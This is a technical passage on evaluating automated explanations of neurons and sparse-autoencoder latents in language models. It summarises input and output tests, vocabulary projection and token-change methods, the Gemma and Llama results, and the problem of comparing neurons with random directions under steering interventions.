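Most automated explanations are based on the examples that activate a unit most strongly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two alternatives. Vocabulary projection applies the logit lens to the unit's vector and uses GPT-4o mini to describe the tokens with the highest and lowest values. Token change holds the unit at a high activation on 32 random prompts and describes the tokens whose scores change most on average.

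They tested descriptions in both directions. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and a description passes if the first five activate the unit more on average. In the output test, the model writes text while the researchers hold the unit at various activations. A judge sees this text along with text produced from two other randomly chosen units, and picks the set that matches the description. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Here are the percentages that passed:

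| Units | Top examples: input | Top examples: output | Vocabulary projection: input | Vocabulary projection: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B latents, residual stream | 56.6 | 49.2 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B latents, MLP | 50.4 | 35.1 | 20.9 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B latents, residual stream | 30.3 | 71.8 | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons, MLP | 85.6 | 36.9 | 71.2 | 45.8 |

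Top examples worked well for describing what activated the Llama neurons but did little to help predict their effect on the output. Assuming the judge either knew the answer or guessed, it knew the answer on about 5% of trials with these descriptions and 19% with vocabulary projection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that output-based descriptions do better on the output test across all models, but for the Llama latents, token change (72.0%) only matched top examples and vocabulary projection did worse.

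The neurons also have much higher input scores than the latents, but this doesn't show that they are easier to understand. A unit that is active on most text would pass about half the time by luck, even with a useless description. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of being active anywhere in ten sentences of 20 tokens each, so with a useless description it would pass about 1% of the time. A random direction would pass by luck about half the time, as a neuron would.

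On the output test, the unit's location seems to matter at least as much as its type. MLP latents in Gemma scored about the same as MLP neurons in Llama with top examples, and both scored far below the residual-stream latents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLPs change the residual stream gradually, which may make the model harder to steer through them. If a study compares MLP neurons with residual-stream latents, the effect of location could look like an advantage of learned directions.

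Input and output descriptions often complement each other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 Gemma latents, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents, covered different aspects that fit together for 23%, and had no clear connection for 13%. For the other 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. Combining the descriptions from all three methods raised the output score to 66.9% for Gemma's residual-stream latents, but for Llama's neurons the combined descriptions scored 44.6%, slightly below vocabulary projection alone.

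### Neurons and random directions on output tests

| Output test | Neurons | Random directions | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped activations (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Intervention score (Paulo and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching text to a description (Gur-Arieh and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these studies tested neurons and random directions on the same output measure. Paulo and colleagues gave neurons fuzzing and detection scores but no intervention scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took their comparison texts from other neurons or latents.

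Belrose and colleagues came closest to testing neurons against random directions on an output measure when they compared neurons' output weights with shuffled ones. The gap was very small, so neurons may have a much smaller advantage on output measures than learned latents do. But the model was small, and the similarity of promoted tokens is only a rough substitute for describing the text a model writes.

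Intervention scoring could fill this gap. Researchers could add a neuron's output weights to the residual stream and compare the effect with that of adding an isotropic random direction at the same point, scaling both to produce equal KL divergence in the model's output. They could also add a random direction in the MLP's hidden layer, which adds a random mixture of all the neurons' output weights to the residual stream. This control would test whether single neurons have clearer effects than mixtures of the same neurons.

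### How far to push

A large push can take a model outside its normal range. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block processes it. If the push αu is much longer than the original vector h, then h + αu points almost exactly along u, and after rescaling the later layers receive nearly the same vector for every prompt. A random direction that happened to make "teapot" more likely might then make the model write "teapot" whatever the prompt, and the explanation "teapots" would score very well.

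Holding the KL divergence fixed limits this problem, but it doesn't make the pushes equally unusual. In the earlier example, raising the cat neuron to 10 gives it a value that occurs on real inputs, but a push of 10 along a random direction is about ten standard deviations, which would practically never occur. If random directions need longer pushes to reach the same divergence, their effects may be hard to describe partly because the pushes take the model outside its normal range.

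Pushing a neuron too hard can also hide what it does. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post that describes its results as highly experimental, reports that moderate pushes on one Gemma 2 2B neuron increased the model's preference for the expected answer, but large pushes in either direction sharply reduced it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used several strengths because, they say, it is hard to find one that has an effect without being destructive.

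Researchers can keep activations closer to their normal range by taking them from real text, as Huang and colleagues did when they swapped values between prompts. Even then, a normal value for one neuron can form an abnormal combination with the values of the others. A small push along a random direction may also change the output too little for anyone to describe, so a low score could mean either that the effect is confusing or that it is negligible. Scoring each direction at several strengths, and reporting how often real activations reach each strength, would help tell these cases apart.
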